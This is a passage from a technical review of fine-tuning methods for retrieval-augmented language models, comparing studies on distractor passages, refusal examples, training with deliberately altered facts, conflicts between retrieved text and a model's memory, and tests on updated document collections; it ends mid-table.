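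They conclude that the model had memorised answers to some extent, but the evidence is weak. With the source removed, a score for how much of the reference answer's meaning the reply covered rose from 74.9% before training to 76.6% after it. On new questions with ordinary search results, the score rose more, from 80.1% to 82.8%, so the tuned model may just have written in a style closer to the reference answers. The tuned model also never said that it did not know, whereas the untuned model did so in six of the 100 cases.

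Shi and colleagues next included examples whose source was missing and whose target was "I don't know".

| Refusal examples | Refusals with the source removed (of 100) | Refusals on ordinary test questions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 64 | 8 |
| 20% | 70 | 12 |

Let m be the share of searches that miss the source. Suppose that a wrong answer and a needless refusal do equal harm, and that all refusals in the last column are needless. Adding the 10% of refusal examples then helps when 64m > 8(1 − m), that is, when m is above about 11%. Going from 10% to 20% helps only when 6m > 4(1 − m), that is, when m is above 40%. These counts are small, and some refusals in the last column may have been correct because the search had failed. More refusal examples could still be worthwhile where a leak is much worse than a refusal, but even at 20% the model answered 30 of the 100 questions.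 Shi and colleagues therefore advise against training on sensitive documents unless each group of users has its own model or LoRA weights.

Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted RAFT similarly. They used P = 70% and took the distractors from their own retriever. When the documents were not enough to answer a question, the target response was a statement that they were insufficient. They also kept the training and test documents separate, so the models could not do well by memorising the test rulebooks during training.

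Deußer and colleagues tuned three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial centre, using only 150 to 200 examples. Scores on RePASs, a measure for regulatory answers, rose from 0.668 to 0.725 for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.673 to 0.713 for Teuken 7B and from 0.594 to 0.666 for Gemma 2 2B. Putting three worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen's score by just as much without training, but lowered the other two models' scores. On questions about Australian case law, the tuned Qwen and Gemma did worse than their untuned versions, while the tuned Teuken did better.

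RePASs is a poor test of whether a model used its passages. The score is

(E − C + O + 1) / 3

where E measures how well the passages support the answer, C how far they contradict it, and O the share of the legal obligations in the passages that the answer covers. Untuned Qwen scored 0.657 with no passages at all, almost the same as its 0.668 with them. Going without passages reduced O by 0.132, but it also reduced C by 0.108, because vague statements seldom contradict anything. Deußer and colleagues found that these closed-book answers misstated obligations and cited nothing. The tuned models did cover more obligations, but RePASs does not measure whether they refused at the right times.

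### Which distractors are worth including

Yoran and colleagues compared their mixture with two simpler kinds of training. The table shows the mixture's average lead over each on three sets of questions.

| Passage in the test | Lead over training without passages | Lead over training on the top result only |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
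| Random passage | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |

Adding worse passages to the training data made almost no difference unless the test passages were random. Random passages are about entirely different questions, and few working search engines return such passages. Training only on Google's top results already includes some failed searches, because the top result sometimes lacks the answer.

Passages that look relevant are a more realistic danger. Yoran and colleagues examined errors that the untuned model made on Natural Questions only when it was given a passage. The wrong answer came from the passage in 77% of cases when the passage was a low-ranked search result, and in 37% when it was random. A passage about an actor in the right television series gives the model a believable wrong name to copy, which an unrelated passage usually does not.

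In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues developed a way to measure how strongly a passage distracts a given model, and used it to select difficult distractors for training. At best, their models were 7.5% more accurate than models trained on conventional RAG data. *RAGShaper* (2026) reports a larger effect for agents that run their own searches. Average accuracy fell from 48.8% to 33.8% when the training data contained no distractors. The researchers had also removed a step that deliberately exposed the agent to bad results while generating training examples, so the missing distractors may not explain the whole drop.

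The choice of passages mattered less in ordinary question answering. Ding and colleagues trained four models with one passage per question and tested them with the top five search results. These are average percentages of exactly correct answers on four datasets.

| Training passage | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
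| Answer passage, if in the top 20 | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| Random choice from the top 20 | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| Passage for another question | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |

Training of any kind helped far more than choosing one kind of passage over another. Training with passages for the wrong question gave nearly the same accuracy as training with answer passages. The top search result was the best choice for both Llama models and within a point of the best for both Qwen models. It is also the easiest to use, because the retriever then sets P automatically and supplies distractors like those in deployment.

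Ding and colleagues argue that careful selection of passages matters less as models improve. On TriviaQA, the best of four methods beat the worst by 14.65% for Llama 2 but by only 4.36% for Llama 3. The averages in the table follow this pattern less clearly. The gap between the best and worst methods was 2.3 points for Llama 2, 3.3 for Llama 3, and below two for both Qwen models. Small differences in the averages are unreliable because one of the four datasets has only 278 test questions.

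Their case is stronger when it comes to elaborate training methods. One of these, invariant risk minimisation, penalises a model whose loss varies between good and bad passages. It did 5.1 points better than training on the top result for Llama 2, but 2.3 points worse for Llama 3 and slightly worse for both Qwen models.

Very small models may need cleaner training passages. On Natural Questions, a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 19.3% after training on answer passages and 16.3% after training on random results. The 72-billion-parameter version scored about a point higher with random results, but Llama 3 70B scored about a point higher with answer passages, so model size alone does not determine which works better.

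### Tests on tasks outside the training set

RAFT prepares a model for one collection of documents. In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that could use retrieval more generally, and tested it mainly on tasks that were not in its training data. They tuned Llama 65B on 20 datasets, including conversation, question answering, summarisation and mathematical reasoning. For most examples, they retrieved several chunks of text and made a separate training example from each, with the right answer as the target. If a chunk was useless, the model had to answer from memory. One dataset also contained questions that its passages could not answer, with "I don't know" as the target.

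RA-DIT also trains the retriever, but Lin and colleagues ran a separate comparison that isolates the reader. These are average scores on six tasks with ten retrieved chunks.

| Llama 65B | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 44.3 | 56.6 |
| Tuned without retrieved chunks | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Tuned with retrieved chunks | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, tuning with retrieved chunks had a clear advantage, mostly on tasks that ask for one fact about a named person or thing. It did worse than ordinary tuning at checking claims and identifying which entity a name refers to. With five worked examples, the untuned model beat both tuned ones. The examples show a model what form the answer should take, so this is further evidence that format explains much of the benefit. Lin and colleagues report larger gains for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter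 versions.

The effect on memory was small. Given five worked examples and no retrieved text, the model tuned with chunks scored 45.4 and the other two scored 46.2. The full RA-DIT model, also without retrieval, beat untuned Llama on seven of eight commonsense tests. Closed-book accuracy often fell more in the controlled experiments, perhaps because those models trained on a narrower set of questions or on passages that were always useful.

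### Similar contexts and the habit of copying

If everything in the prompt is closely related to the question, training does little to teach a model to tell useful text from useless text. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrast Matters* with prompts that contained solved examples of the task instead of documents. The main task was translation from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian or Tamil, and a typical prompt held up to five translated sentences followed by a new one to translate. They also tested converting questions into database queries and other formal representations.

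They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and varied how closely the solved examples resembled the new sentence. When a close match was available at test time, models trained on random examples gained almost nothing from it and did worse than models trained with no examples. Models trained only on the most similar examples used close matches well, but in most settings they were weaker when no close match existed.

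Malu and colleagues measured copying by putting a paraphrase of the test sentence in the prompt and then shuffling the translations, so that each sentence had the wrong one. A model that matches sentences by meaning should follow the translation attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies indiscriminately may reproduce any of the others. Training on similar examples led to more indiscriminate copying and weaker learning of the task than the alternatives did. No user would supply such a scrambled prompt, so the test can detect a tendency to copy but not how often it would cause errors in real use.

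To fix this, they vary the similarity of the examples both between prompts and within them. Some training prompts contain only random examples, some contain only close matches, and others mix one similar example with random ones. They also add paraphrases to some prompts so that the model sees near-identical matches. The resulting models did well across the whole range of similarity and copied less. Accuracy fell on close matches without the paraphrases, and on moderate matches without the real similar examples.

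RAFT's prompts with the answer passage among distractors resemble the prompts with one similar example among random ones, and its prompts without the answer resemble those with only random examples. The comparison has limits, because a translation example shows how to do a task, while a retrieved passage supplies a fact that a RAG system should often copy.

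## Trials of training with altered passages: following the text or choosing a source

Researchers often fine-tune models on passages in which they have replaced the right answer with a false one, but for two opposite purposes. Some want the model to follow the passage even when it contradicts what the model has memorised, while others want source selection, in which the model keeps its own answer when the passage is wrong. Both groups say they are making RAG more reliable, yet a model that learns one of these behaviours will do badly on tests of the other.

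### One question, two opposite targets

ConFiQA, a collection of questions with altered passages, includes a question about who is head of state of the country where Bobby Moore, the English footballer, holds citizenship. According to the original facts, the answer is Charles III. In the altered passage, Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.

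Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced ConFiQA in *Context-DPO*, where they train models to answer "Željko Komšić" and avoid "Charles III". In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also use ConFiQA but count the true answer as correct, so their method trains a model to answer "Charles III" if it already knows that answer.

Either target can make sense, because an altered passage may stand for an update or for an error.

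### Training a model to follow the passage

Longpre and colleagues wanted to stop T5 from repeating answers it had memorised from Natural Questions. For each retrieved training passage that contained the right answer, they added a copy that replaced the answer with another of the same type, such as a different person or date, and trained the model to give the new answer. The extra examples equalled 25% of the original training set.

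| Test questions | Memorisation ratio, before and after | Accuracy on unaltered passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5%, 2.6% | 70.9%, 64.9% |
| New questions, familiar answers | 27.1%, 1.9% | 62.7%, 64.2% |
| New questions, new answers | 1.5%, 0.0% | 32.9%, 40.0% |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3%, 0.6% | 21.4%, 25.8% |

The memorisation ratio fell almost to zero, and accuracy rose by 7 points on questions with new answers and by 4 points on NewsQA, which T5 had not trained on. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 6 points, presumably because memorised answers had been helping there. Every test passage supported an answer, so these results don't show how the model performs when a search fails to find a supporting passage. The benefit may also be narrow, since Goyal and colleagues found that training on altered passages helped only on tests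 that resembled those passages.

Training a model to follow every passage would also teach it to copy from irrelevant ones. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, tried to avoid this with knowledge-aware fine-tuning, which sets a different target for each kind of passage.

| Passage in the training example | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Supports the right answer | The right answer |
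| Altered to support a false answer | The false answer |
| Irrelevant to the question | The model's own closed-book answer before tuning |
| None | The model's own closed-book answer before tuning |

Each target also includes a short note on whether the answer came from the passage. When the passage is irrelevant, the model learns to give the answer it would have given without it, even if that answer is wrong. RAFT instead trains the model to give the right answer, whether or not the model already knew it.

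Li and colleagues tested this on T5 and on PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. They altered passages for questions that all the untuned models could answer from memory. The largest PaLM model followed these passages 24 times as often after knowledge-aware fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning, in which the target was always the right answer. It also avoided copying from irrelevant passages six times as often. However, an answer counted as not copied whenever most of its words were missing from the passage, so a model could pass by giving a wrong answer from memory.

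The models did not seem to memorise the false answers during training. When asked the same questions without passages, T5 XXL gave the false training answer 6.8% of the time, up from 6.6% before tuning, and the largest PaLM model did so 0.7% of the time, up from 0.6%. This fits the results of Lee and colleagues, whose models memorised fewer false answers when a matching passage was in the prompt.

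Cleaner training data achieved much of the effect without any altered passages. After ordinary fine-tuning, T5 XXL followed altered passages 37% of the time and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model 15%. When Li and colleagues used their own targets without the altered examples, and also dropped TriviaQA, whose search results often fail to support the answer, the rates rose to 69% and 52%. A developer who wants a model to follow its passages more often could start by removing training examples whose passages do not support their answers.

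Context-DPO uses pairs of answers instead of a single target. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer one reply to another. Here the preferred reply reasons from the altered passage to the false answer, and the rejected reply reasons from the real facts to the true one. If π is a reply's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the original model, the quantity that training reduces is

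−log σ(β × [log(π/π₀ for the preferred reply) − log(π/π₀ for the rejected reply)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to its starting point, than the rejected one.

Bi and colleagues compared the tuned models with untuned models, which they tested with and without a prompt designed to make them follow the passage. The table shows how often each gave the altered answer on ConFiQA's simplest questions, which depend on one fact, and on altered passages from Natural Questions.

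| Model | ConFiQA: untuned | ConFiQA: special prompt | ConFiQA: Context-DPO | Natural Questions: untuned | Natural Questions: special prompt | Natural Questions: Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 92.3% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 69.7% | 60.7% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 78.6% | 54.5% | 85.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 74.3% | 54.8% | 87.0% | 92.5% |

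On Natural Questions, the prompt alone produced most of the improvement. Training had a clearer advantage on ConFiQA, especially for Llama 3. The headline gains of 35% to 280% are averages of relative increases, which look large when the starting rate is low. Qwen2's 280% corresponds to a rise from about 19% to 63% across the three parts of ConFiQA.

Training on the preferred replies alone had almost no effect, raising Qwen2's rate on the simplest questions from 24.0% to 24.8%. Bi and colleagues conclude that training must include the rejected replies too. But Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues both changed their models' behaviour with ordinary fine-tuning, so the settings of this run may partly explain the small effect.

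Altered passages can be made in bulk with little computing. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) produced 99,094 of them from SQuAD and TriviaQA in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. The program finds the name, date or number that answers the question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953.

The replacements can be crude. In a passage about the actor David Soul, "Chicago" became "Amritsar", which produced "Amritsar, Illinois" as his birthplace and a mention of the Amritsar White Sox. In another published example, the target answer changed from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the extract printed beside it still names the Maldives. An audit of 200 examples found no faults, but it checked only mechanical points, such as whether the new name was present and the old one gone.

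Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so its value for training is unknown. Training on examples like "Amritsar, Illinois" could do harm, because it rewards the model for ignoring inconsistencies that might reveal a false passage.

### The cost of following false passages

A model trained to follow altered passages may also accept false ones when it is used. Bi and colleagues tested for side effects on TruthfulQA, where scores changed by about a point on average. But they gave the models no passages in that test, so it shows only that the training did not damage the models' memory.

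Every altered passage in ConFiQA is false, so when Qwen2's score rose from 24.0% to 74.3%, the model accepted false statements about well-known people roughly three times as often.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, provide a comparison on a test they did not train for. One of their baselines, Trustworthy-Alignment, uses reinforcement learning to reward the altered passage's answer. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on RAMDocs, a test built from conflicting documents. On conflicts between documents and memory, Trustworthy-Alignment scored 30.8 against 36.0 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 44.1 against 49.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 43.7 against 48.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. (The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the right one.)

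A consistent loss of four to five points is some indirect evidence for the objection. The two methods differ in more than the answer they reward, and the scores do not show how many errors came from accepting a false document. Uzunoglu and colleagues measured the harm more directly, and found large losses on misleading documents after training on documents that were always useful. But they did not alter any training passages, so no experiment here isolates the harm from altering them.

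The risk matters less where an organisation controls its documents. A company that answers questions from its own approved manuals may reasonably want the model to follow them every time. The same training is much riskier for a system that searches the open web.

### TRACE: labelling the source that is right

Huang and colleagues developed TRACE to teach source selection. For each training example, it records whether the model's memory or the passage is right. They first ask the untuned model the question without a passage to see what it can answer from memory.

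Next, models debate the question and the passage. The model to be trained proposes answers, a larger model (Qwen3 32B) criticises them, and a third model decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. The debate produces right answers, wrong answers and cases where criticism led the model to abandon a right answer. The debate is not used after training, so the finished model needs no extra computation to run.

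They then compare both sources with the known right answer and label the example.

| Label | Memory | Passage | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Right | Wrong | To keep its own answer |
| External | Wrong | Right | To use the passage |
| Both | Right | Right | To answer as usual |
| Discarded | Wrong | Wrong | Nothing |

If the model answers "Charles III" without the passage, the Bobby Moore example gets the label "internal". "Charles III" is the answer to learn, and "Željko Komšić" becomes a wrong candidate if it came up in the debate. The main loss has a term for each:

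−log p(right answer) + λ × [−log(1 − p(wrong candidate))]

TRACE calculates both terms token by token, and λ sets the weight of the second. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9, the second term is 2.3 before weighting, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.1. Training therefore penalises wrong tokens most heavily when the model gives them a high probability. Further weights let the developers emphasise particular labels and kinds of example.

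This kind of tuning can make a model stop too early. Huang and colleagues found answers such as "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom" and "First" for "First Lady of the United States", where the model had apparently chosen the right source. To correct this, they gave later tokens in an answer more weight and penalised the model for making an end marker likely before the answer was complete.

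These corrections contributed more than the debate did. On ConFiQA, the full method averaged 65.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The average fell to 61.4% without the corrections and to 62.8% without the debate. When the model debated only with copies of itself, the average was 64.1%, so the stronger critic and judge added 1.4 percentage points.

### Knowledgeable-R1: rewarding answers from memory

Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, uses rewards instead of source labels. In the form of reinforcement learning it builds on, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question and each earns a reward for matching the right answer. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

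advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If the model always sees the passage during training, it may never produce the answer it would have given from memory, so that answer can't be rewarded. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore collects some answers with the passage in the prompt and some without. It then adjusts how likely the model is to repeat the answers it gave without the passage when the passage is in the prompt.

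Suppose the passage is false, and one of four answers written with it is right, compared with three of four written without it. Across all eight answers, the mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Training makes the three right answers written without the passage more likely even when the false passage is present. The answers written with the passage also receive a second advantage, calculated among themselves, which favours the passage when both sources do well.

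Passages are usually helpful, so closed-book answers would normally earn mostly penalties and the model would stop giving them. To prevent this, the method multiplies their negative advantages by a number between 0.01 and 1. In one ConFiQA run, automatic adjustment lowered this number to 0.01 within eight steps, so failed closed-book answers were barely penalised. Fixing the number at 0.01 gave an average of 56.0%, against 56.4% with automatic adjustment. Most of the benefit on ConFiQA therefore came from barely penalising these failures.

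Developers can adjust the balance between accuracy with correct passages and accuracy with altered ones. On ConFiQA's hardest questions, which depend on several altered facts, training with the default weights gave 75.5% accuracy with correct passages and 37.3% with altered ones. Doubling the weight on answers written with the passage gave 78.0% and 32.7%. GRPO with the passage always in the prompt gave 77.4% and 19.7%.

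### Results by type of passage

The table compares the methods on Qwen 2.5 7B by the percentage of answers that are exactly correct. The figures for correct, altered and partly relevant passages are averages over three sets of questions. CK-PLUG and Astute RAG leave the model's weights unchanged.

| Method | Correct passages | Altered passages | Both versions together | Irrelevant passages | Partly relevant passages |
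|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no passages | 28.0 | 28.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| Untuned, with passages | 68.8 | 10.9 | 59.5 | 62.2 | 16.4 |
| CK-PLUG | 70.0 | 9.2 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 17.9 |
| Astute RAG | 69.7 | 10.1 | 54.2 | 56.7 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8 | 22.6 | 68.5 | 66.6 | 24.7 |
| GRPO with passages | 78.3 | 24.2 | 75.3 | 66.5 | 24.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 76.3 | 67.6 | 27.0 |
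| TRACE | 89.6 | 41.4 | 90.6 | 69.1 | 26.4 |

Knowledgeable-R1 scored about one point lower than GRPO on correct passages and nearly 13 points higher on altered ones. On these averages, it is the better choice when more than about 8% of prompts contain only false evidence.

TRACE's advantage over Knowledgeable-R1 was largest on correct passages and when correct and altered versions appeared together. On Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE was no better at resisting altered passages, averaging 46.2% against Knowledgeable-R1's 47.0%, and it scored 4 points lower on partly relevant passages. Huang and colleagues suggest that questions with partly relevant passages depend more on finding and combining evidence than on choosing between sources.

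The comparison is less direct than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues probably reused earlier results for every other method, since their figures for those methods match the ones in the Knowledgeable-R1 paper to the second decimal place. A much larger model also helped prepare TRACE's training data. And because the scoring requires an exact match, some of TRACE's lead may come from the corrections that make it finish its answers.

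Better source selection cannot explain all the gains on altered passages. Without passages, the untuned model was right 28.0% of the time, so a model that ignored every false passage and answered from the same memory would score the same. Both Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE scored well above that.

A further test in the Knowledgeable-R1 paper helps to explain the excess. On multi-step questions with one altered fact, the untuned model scored 25.9% without passages, and the trained model scored 18 points higher, 43.9%, with altered passages. But training had raised the model's accuracy without passages to 36.7%, which could account for up to 11 of those points. The rest may come from the true parts of the passages, since only one fact per question was false.

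The closed-book gain could reflect new facts, better reasoning or more practice with the answer format. Reasoning or format practice probably contributed, because GRPO training, which always included passages, also raised closed-book accuracy, to 31.5%.

The two groups of researchers also describe untuned models very differently. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the altered answer to only 12.1% of ConFiQA's simplest questions and concluded that models rely too much on memory. On the same kind of question, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the true answer only 11.3% of the time with an altered passage, against 32.3% without one, and the Knowledgeable-R1 researchers concluded that models rely too much on passages. The studies used different models, prompts and marking rules. Bi and colleagues did not count a reply as following the passage if it also mentioned the true answer, whereas the later study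 marked only the final answer. A developer should therefore measure a model's behaviour with the intended prompt before deciding whether to train it to rely more on passages or more on memory.

### ReCon: balancing two kinds of conflict

Retrieved passages can contradict the model's memory or each other. Ma and colleagues found that a model trained on both kinds of conflict together tends to improve more on one of them, and they designed ReCon to correct this.

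In ReCon, the model writes five answers to each question and receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If all five are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If one is right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer then has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5, so the average absolute advantage is 0.8. A type of conflict for which the model often gets all five answers wrong therefore has little influence on training.

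ReCon tracks the average size of the advantages for each type of question. When the gap is large enough, it returns to questions of the weaker type that the model recently failed on all five attempts. It picks a failed attempt in which the model was uncertain but gave the right answer a relatively high probability, restarts the reasoning at a point where uncertainty rose sharply, and samples new endings from there.

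Ma and colleagues trained on ConflictBANK, a set of questions with supporting and conflicting evidence, and tested on it and RAMDocs. These are the word-overlap scores for Qwen 2.5 7B. KCR is a method designed for passages that disagree.

| Method | ConflictBANK: passages disagree | ConflictBANK: passages against memory | RAMDocs: passages disagree | RAMDocs: passages against memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
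| CK-PLUG (no training) | 63.2 | 47.7 | 42.3 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 57.2 | 49.2 |
| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 | 59.4 | 46.1 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 56.6 | 52.3 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 58.0 |

ReCon matched KCR on disagreements between passages and beat Knowledgeable-R1 on conflicts with memory. When Ma and colleagues removed the targeting and gave the same amount of extra sampling to failed questions of either type, the score for conflicts with memory fell from 83.0 to 74.2, about the same as with GRPO.

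Training on one type of conflict and then the other also worked badly. After training on disagreements between passages and then on conflicts with memory, the model scored 70.8 on the first type, nearly 8 points less than after GRPO training on a mix of the two. The reverse order lowered the score on conflicts with memory by 5 points. A developer who adds conflict training in stages should therefore retest the earlier skill after each stage.

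### Methods that leave the model's weights alone

CK-PLUG checks for signs of conflict during generation and changes the probabilities of the affected tokens. Astute RAG has the model write out relevant information from memory, groups this text and the retrieved passages by whether they agree, and then answers. On ConFiQA's altered passages, neither method did better than simply putting the passages in the prompt, for either Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

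These may not be fair tests of either idea. CK-PLUG can be set to favour memory or the passage, so another setting might do better on false passages. Astute RAG needs a model that can follow multi-step instructions, and Wang and colleagues designed it for much stronger models than Llama 3.1 8B. With that model it scored 1.65% on HotpotQA, against 24.4% for the plain prompt, which looks more like a failure to produce a usable answer than poor judgement about sources.

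Training gave less of an advantage on RAMDocs, the unfamiliar test. With Qwen 2.5 7B, ReCon beat CK-PLUG by 35 points on ConflictBANK's conflicts with memory but by 19 on those in RAMDocs. With the 3-billion-parameter version, CK-PLUG scored 39.3 on the RAMDocs conflicts, better than GRPO (36.0) and level with Knowledgeable-R1. Some of what the trained models learned was evidently specific to the style of the training set.

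Other methods act inside the model. CoRect, which also needs no training, identifies feed-forward layers that have a suppressive effect and corrects the model's internal state as it generates. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, take a middle course by leaving the language model unchanged and training a small controller. The controller multiplies each feed-forward layer's output by a number α:

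new state = old state + α × feed-forward output

Because feed-forward layers are associated with stored facts, an α below 1 should weaken the influence of memory and an α above 1 should strengthen it. Every α starts at 1, so the model initially behaves as before, and reinforcement learning then teaches the controller to vary α with the text. SPARK adds less than 0.01% to the number of trainable parameters and improves on competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard RAG tasks. Removing the controller restores the original model, whereas full fine-tuning can be undone only if someone has kept a copy. But SPARK's training rewards faithfulness, so the concern about false passages may apply here too.

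### What could reveal a false passage

During training, the label or reward depends on the known right answer. In use, the model has only the question, the passage and its own memory, so it can distinguish true passages from false ones only if they differ in some way it can detect.

Relevance is easier to judge than truth. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a passage about Norman art in Britain does not explain how British art survived in Normandy. A model can detect that mismatch, but it can't determine in the same way whether a passage that names a new head of state is correct.

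One possible clue is how well the passage fits the model's memory. Longpre and colleagues compared T5's confidence in its answers before and after they altered each passage. The model was more confident with the original in 74% of cases when the answer was familiar from training, and in 64% when it was not. Chance would give 50%, so confidence is a real but weak signal, and it is harder to use in practice because an operator has only one version of the passage.

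Careless editing can also reveal that a passage has been altered. ConFiQA's passages began as true descriptions written by GPT-4, in which names were then swapped, so a passage may call Bobby Moore American while its other details still describe an English footballer. A model could learn to notice such mismatches, but this would help little when a false passage is consistent.

TRACE's results suggest that it found a clue of some kind. When the prompt contained both the true and the altered version, a model that picked the true answer whenever it knew it, and otherwise guessed between the two, would score about

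29.7% + ½ × 70.3% = 64.8%

The untuned model scored 59.5%, but TRACE scored 90.6%, about the same as with correct passages alone. TRACE must have recognised the true version in many cases where it could not have recalled the answer. It may have relied on partial knowledge, since recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, or on signs of the editing. The scores do not show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by having one language model rewrite both the true and the false passages, which would remove the signs of editing.

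If TRACE can usually detect altered text, its score of 41.4% on altered passages alone may depend more on what the model has memorised than on whether it trusts the passage. Often the model has not memorised the right answer, and the best reply would be that it doesn't know. TRACE is not trained to give this reply, because its training discards examples in which both the passage and the model's memory are wrong.

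Knowledgeable-R1 tested whether its model had merely learned how often passages are wrong. It varied the share of altered passages in training and evaluated the model on multi-step questions with one altered fact.

| Altered passages in training | GRPO, altered passages | Knowledgeable-R1, altered passages | Knowledgeable-R1, correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 17.3% | 72.1% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 29.3% | 73.8% |
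| 50% | 26.9% | 43.9% | 75.1% |

They take the improvement at 1% as evidence that the model learned to recognise unreliable passages, but the improvement was small, since the untuned model scored 13.5%. The last column is better evidence, because a model that had only become more suspicious should have done worse on correct passages as the share of altered ones rose, and the tuned model did slightly better. It seems to have learned to distinguish unreliable passages from correct ones, though only after seeing many labelled examples. Few ordinary document collections contain that many known falsehoods, so a developer would have to create them.

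The evidence only partly settles whether the skill transfers to new kinds of conflict. On conflicts with memory, ReCon beat GRPO by 8.8 points on both ConflictBANK and RAMDocs with Qwen 2.5 7B, and its leads on the two tests were within half a point of each other with the other two models. That is encouraging, although ReCon itself scored 25 points lower on RAMDocs than on ConflictBANK. After training on HotpotQA, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by about 4 points on another multi-step test, 2WikiMultiHopQA. On a third, MuSiQue, it matched GRPO with Qwen and was 2 points behind with Llama. Those tests mix useful passages with distractors, so they do not show whether Knowledgeable-R1 can recognise a new kind of false passage.

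True passages that contradict a confident memory are a harder test. Knowledgeable-R1's design favours the passage when both sources do well, partly so that the model will accept updated facts. It scored only about 3 points below GRPO where the passage was right and memory was wrong, but the model had probably never been able to answer many of those questions, so they don't test whether it would replace an outdated answer. If a stronger conflict with memory makes the model more likely to reject a passage, it will be most likely to reject updates about famous people or countries, where its outdated answers are most strongly memorised.

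## Tests on updated and unfamiliar documents

A model fine-tuned on one set of documents will often have to answer from others, because organisations revise their manuals and take on new subjects. Many trials don't test this. For example, RAFT's developers tested it only on the collections used in training, and Longpre and colleagues tried unfamiliar news questions but did not update a collection between training and testing. Other researchers have updated the collection, and some have taken models that run their own searches and tested them with new questions, search engines and facts.

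### Moving to a newer Wikipedia or a new subject

In *Towards Better Generalization in Open-Domain Question Answering by Mitigating Context Memorization*, Zhang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024) studied Atlas-XL, a 3-billion-parameter system whose retriever and reader are trained together. They fine-tuned it on Natural Questions with either the 2017 or the 2018 version of Wikipedia, then tested it with the 2018 version. They also took a model tuned with Wikipedia and tested it on biomedical questions, with PubMed papers as the documents.

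| Training | Test with 2018 Wikipedia | Test with PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Old collection only | 56.9 | 41.2 |
| Old collection, then new | 59.5 | 68.8 |
| New collection only | 62.2 | 69.7 |

The model tuned on the 2017 version of Wikipedia scored 58.8 on Natural Questions with the 2017 documents but only 56.9 with the 2018 ones, even though the dataset dates from 2018 and its questions should be easier to answer with the newer version. Further tuning closed about half of the gap to the model that had used the 2018 version from the start.

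The remaining 2.7 points may not all come from the old documents. The model that switched collections had trained on the same questions twice, and extra passes can also cause overfitting. A model tuned twice on the 2018 version would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

The move to PubMed cost far more at first, but further tuning closed almost the whole gap. The Wikipedia model mainly seems to have lacked practice with biomedical questions and documents. If memorised Wikipedia facts had been the main obstacle, one would expect a larger difference to remain after tuning. (The paper labels the 41.2 as exact match in one place and as a word-overlap score in another, so the size of the initial gap is uncertain.)

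### Did memorised passages cause the loss?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reader's errors to its memorising the old documents. To test this, they gave the reader correct passages from the 2018 Wikipedia, which ruled out retrieval errors. They then counted how many of its wrong answers overlapped with the corresponding 2017 passages.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Wrong answers that overlap with 2017 passages |
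|---|---|---|---|
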